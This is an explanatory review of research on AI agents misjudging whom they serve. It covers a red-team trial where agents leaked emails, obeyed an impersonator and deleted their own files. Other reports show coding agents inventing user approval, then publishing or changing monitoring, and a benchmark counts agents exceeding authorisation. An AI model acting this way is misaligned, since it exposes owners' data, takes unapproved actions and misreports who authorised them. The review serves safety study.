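In the best-documented live trial, the counterparties were people. For *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran six OpenClaw agents for two weeks, four on the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an owner, an email account, its own virtual machine and access to a Discord server, where other people and agents could write to it. Twenty researchers tried to make the agents misbehave.

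The agents complied with most requests from people who weren't their owners if the requests didn't look harmful. Two agents on Claude Opus 4.6, called Doug and Mira, ran commands, listed files and transferred data for a researcher who gave no good reason for asking. Not all of this was confusion, because the owners had put their agents on a shared server and told them to introduce themselves to colleagues, so an agent could reasonably infer that it should be helpful.

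In the worst disclosure, a researcher told Ash, an agent running Kimi K2.5, that time was short, accused it of breaching privacy, and then asked for a table of all emails since the day before. Ash returned 124 records with senders and subject lines, most of them unrelated to the researcher. When he asked for the contents, Ash sent the text of nine emails that didn't concern him.

Ash can't have taken this man for its owner, because he wrote under his own name. It may have treated a visitor's request as enough authority to open its owner's mailbox, or it may have been persuaded by his urgency and blame. The transcript fits both explanations, and also a simpler one, in which Ash had no clear instruction about who could see the mail and defaulted to being helpful.

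A different incident shows that Ash did rank people. It had published several researchers' names without asking, and one of the researchers demanded one remedy after another, rejecting each as inadequate. Ash deleted the names from its memory files and finally agreed to leave the server. Then its owner told it to ignore the demands, and it immediately said it would stay. Ash put its owner first as soon as he spoke but gave way to the most insistent person present while he was silent, so persuasion is the most likely of the three failures here.

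Ash mistook a researcher for its owner after he changed his Discord display name to the owner's. In the channel where they had been talking, Ash noticed that the account's permanent ID hadn't changed and refused his requests. The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same name. Ash had no record there of the earlier exchange, so it accepted him as the owner, deleted its own memory and configuration files on his orders, and gave him administrative access. The software had correctly reported the sender's display name, but anyone could choose that name. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's permanent ID into the agent's instructions, which would give Ash something to check in every channel.

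Other agents paid more attention to what people asked for than to who was asking. A researcher asked an agent called Jarvis for the Social Security number in one of its owner's emails, and it refused. He then asked for the emails, and Jarvis sent them without redacting the number or the bank details. An agent that had decided the researcher wasn't entitled to the owner's mail would have refused both times. Jarvis seems to have reacted to the words "Social Security number", much as fine-tuned models react to the wording of familiar attacks.

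The agents also resisted many attempts to manipulate them, including fake system commands and instructions hidden in an image. When a researcher asked Doug and Mira separately to move a file, Mira complied and Doug refused, and Doug later warned Mira that the request looked like a probe. Someone also emailed both agents, claiming to be their real owner and saying that an impostor controlled the owner's accounts. Both agents dismissed the story, but they checked it by asking the Discord account that the impostor had supposedly taken over, so they would have received the same reassurance if the story had been true.

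Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that such failures can happen, and say they weren't estimating how often. Several researchers tried to impersonate an owner before one succeeded, and the team didn't write up every failed attempt, so readers can't calculate a failure rate from these cases. They also can't use the cases to compare Kimi with Claude, because the two models' agents dealt with different people and requests. The cases do show that an agent can lose track of whose agent it is because someone talks to it, without any hidden text or forged marker.

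### Approvals that no user gave

In one test, an agent called Flux saw its own Discord messages come back labelled with its user ID and concluded that a second copy of itself was speaking. It replied to the supposed copy for about six minutes. Users of coding agents have reported models writing something and then treating it as if the user had written it.

Dwyer (2026), in *The worst bug I’ve seen so far in Claude Code*, describes asking Anthropic's coding agent to preview an article and list its five worst errors. Claude found five, wrote that they were all intentional and that it should publish, and then published the article with the errors. When Dwyer asked what had happened, Claude replied that the message telling it to publish had come from him. In another session, Claude asked whether it should keep looking for flights, answered on his behalf that it had done enough, and stopped.

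In *Claude mixes up who said what*, Dwyer (2026) collected similar reports from other people. One user's agent wrote an instruction to shut down a machine with an expensive processor, then attributed the instruction to the user. Another agent asked whether to save its changes and took its own question as consent. On the forum LessWrong, Young reported that Claude Code, left alone to monitor training runs, sometimes wrote itself a message headed as though a human had sent it, then followed the message's instructions to change how it monitored the runs. Young and a colleague saw this with Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

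All of these are cases of misattribution, and they can happen without a counterparty. The van buyer's delegate might ask her whether to accept 9,800, write "yes, go ahead" under its own question, and pay, mistaking its own text for her instruction.

The reports don't establish the cause. Dwyer at first blamed the software around the model, which could be storing the model's text under the user label, the kind of error He and colleagues studied. Readers then told him about similar behaviour in other interfaces and with other companies' models, often late in very long conversations, which points towards the models as the cause. A model that judges a text's source partly by its tone, as the role probes suggest some do, could write a sentence in a user's voice and then read it as the user's. Telling the two causes apart would require the exact string the model received, because a screenshot of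 the chat window doesn't show whether the sentence was between user markers or inside the model's own turn.

Asking the model doesn't settle it either. Claude insisted that Dwyer had written the message about the errors. Another user in Young's thread described a case in which Claude told itself to save some work. When the user interrupted to say he hadn't typed that, Claude agreed, but it may have checked or may simply have accepted what he said.

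One commenter on the thread worried that a model could invent a user's permission to skip a failing test so that it could cheat without disobeying. None of the reported cases shows such a motive. The invented flight-search message, for example, cut short a task the user wanted done, with no obvious gain to the model. But as Dwyer observes, people tend to notice these messages only when they authorise something bad, so complaints are a poor guide to how often models invent harmless ones.

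### Overstepping without anyone's prompting

A delegate can also exceed its instructions when nobody has impersonated the principal or argued with it. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built from 44 documented cases of agents going further than their users had asked. Each of its 286 tasks specifies what the user requested, what counts as finishing the job, and which actions lie outside the request. In one task, the user wants a compilation error diagnosed and allows the agent to consult a forum. In one run, the agent found the right fix but also posted some of the user's code on the forum from the user's account.

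The agent is able to take the forbidden action in the test environment, because the test measures whether it will refrain. Pressure to overstep comes from the user's own settings in some tasks, and in others from files, service records, stored memories or messages from other people. A simulated user answers the agent's questions and refuses proposals that go beyond the request, but never volunteers a warning.

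Zhang and colleagues ran four models, at two levels of reasoning effort, in three kinds of agent software. Agents did something outside the request in 19.2 per cent of the 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6 per cent for GLM 5.3, both at high effort in the same software. The overall rate was almost the same at the higher level of effort (19.1 per cent) as at the lower (19.3 per cent).

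In matched tasks, ordinary pressures led agents to overstep in 23.5 per cent of runs, and malicious injections did so in 17.6 per cent. This suggests that models have learned to resist text that looks hostile better than they resist their own tendency to overstep to finish a task. It doesn't mean that attacks are less dangerous, because the injections were fixed. Agents also overstepped slightly more often when the extra action did no direct harm (20.8 per cent) than when it did (17.9 per cent).

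Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0 per cent of runs, compared with 21.6 per cent for those that didn't. Asking may have prevented some of the errors, but agents may also ask more often in tasks where the boundary is easy to see. The benchmark didn't assign agents to ask or not, so its results don't show how much asking helped.

Most of these lapses fit none of the three failures. The agent knows who its principal is and has received no orders from anyone else, but it still does something the principal never allowed. A van buyer's delegate could pay 9,800 in the same way after an honest email from the seller, because it had come to treat getting the van as its whole task. Blaming such a payment on the counterfeit line therefore requires running the same negotiation without the line to see how often the delegate overspends anyway.
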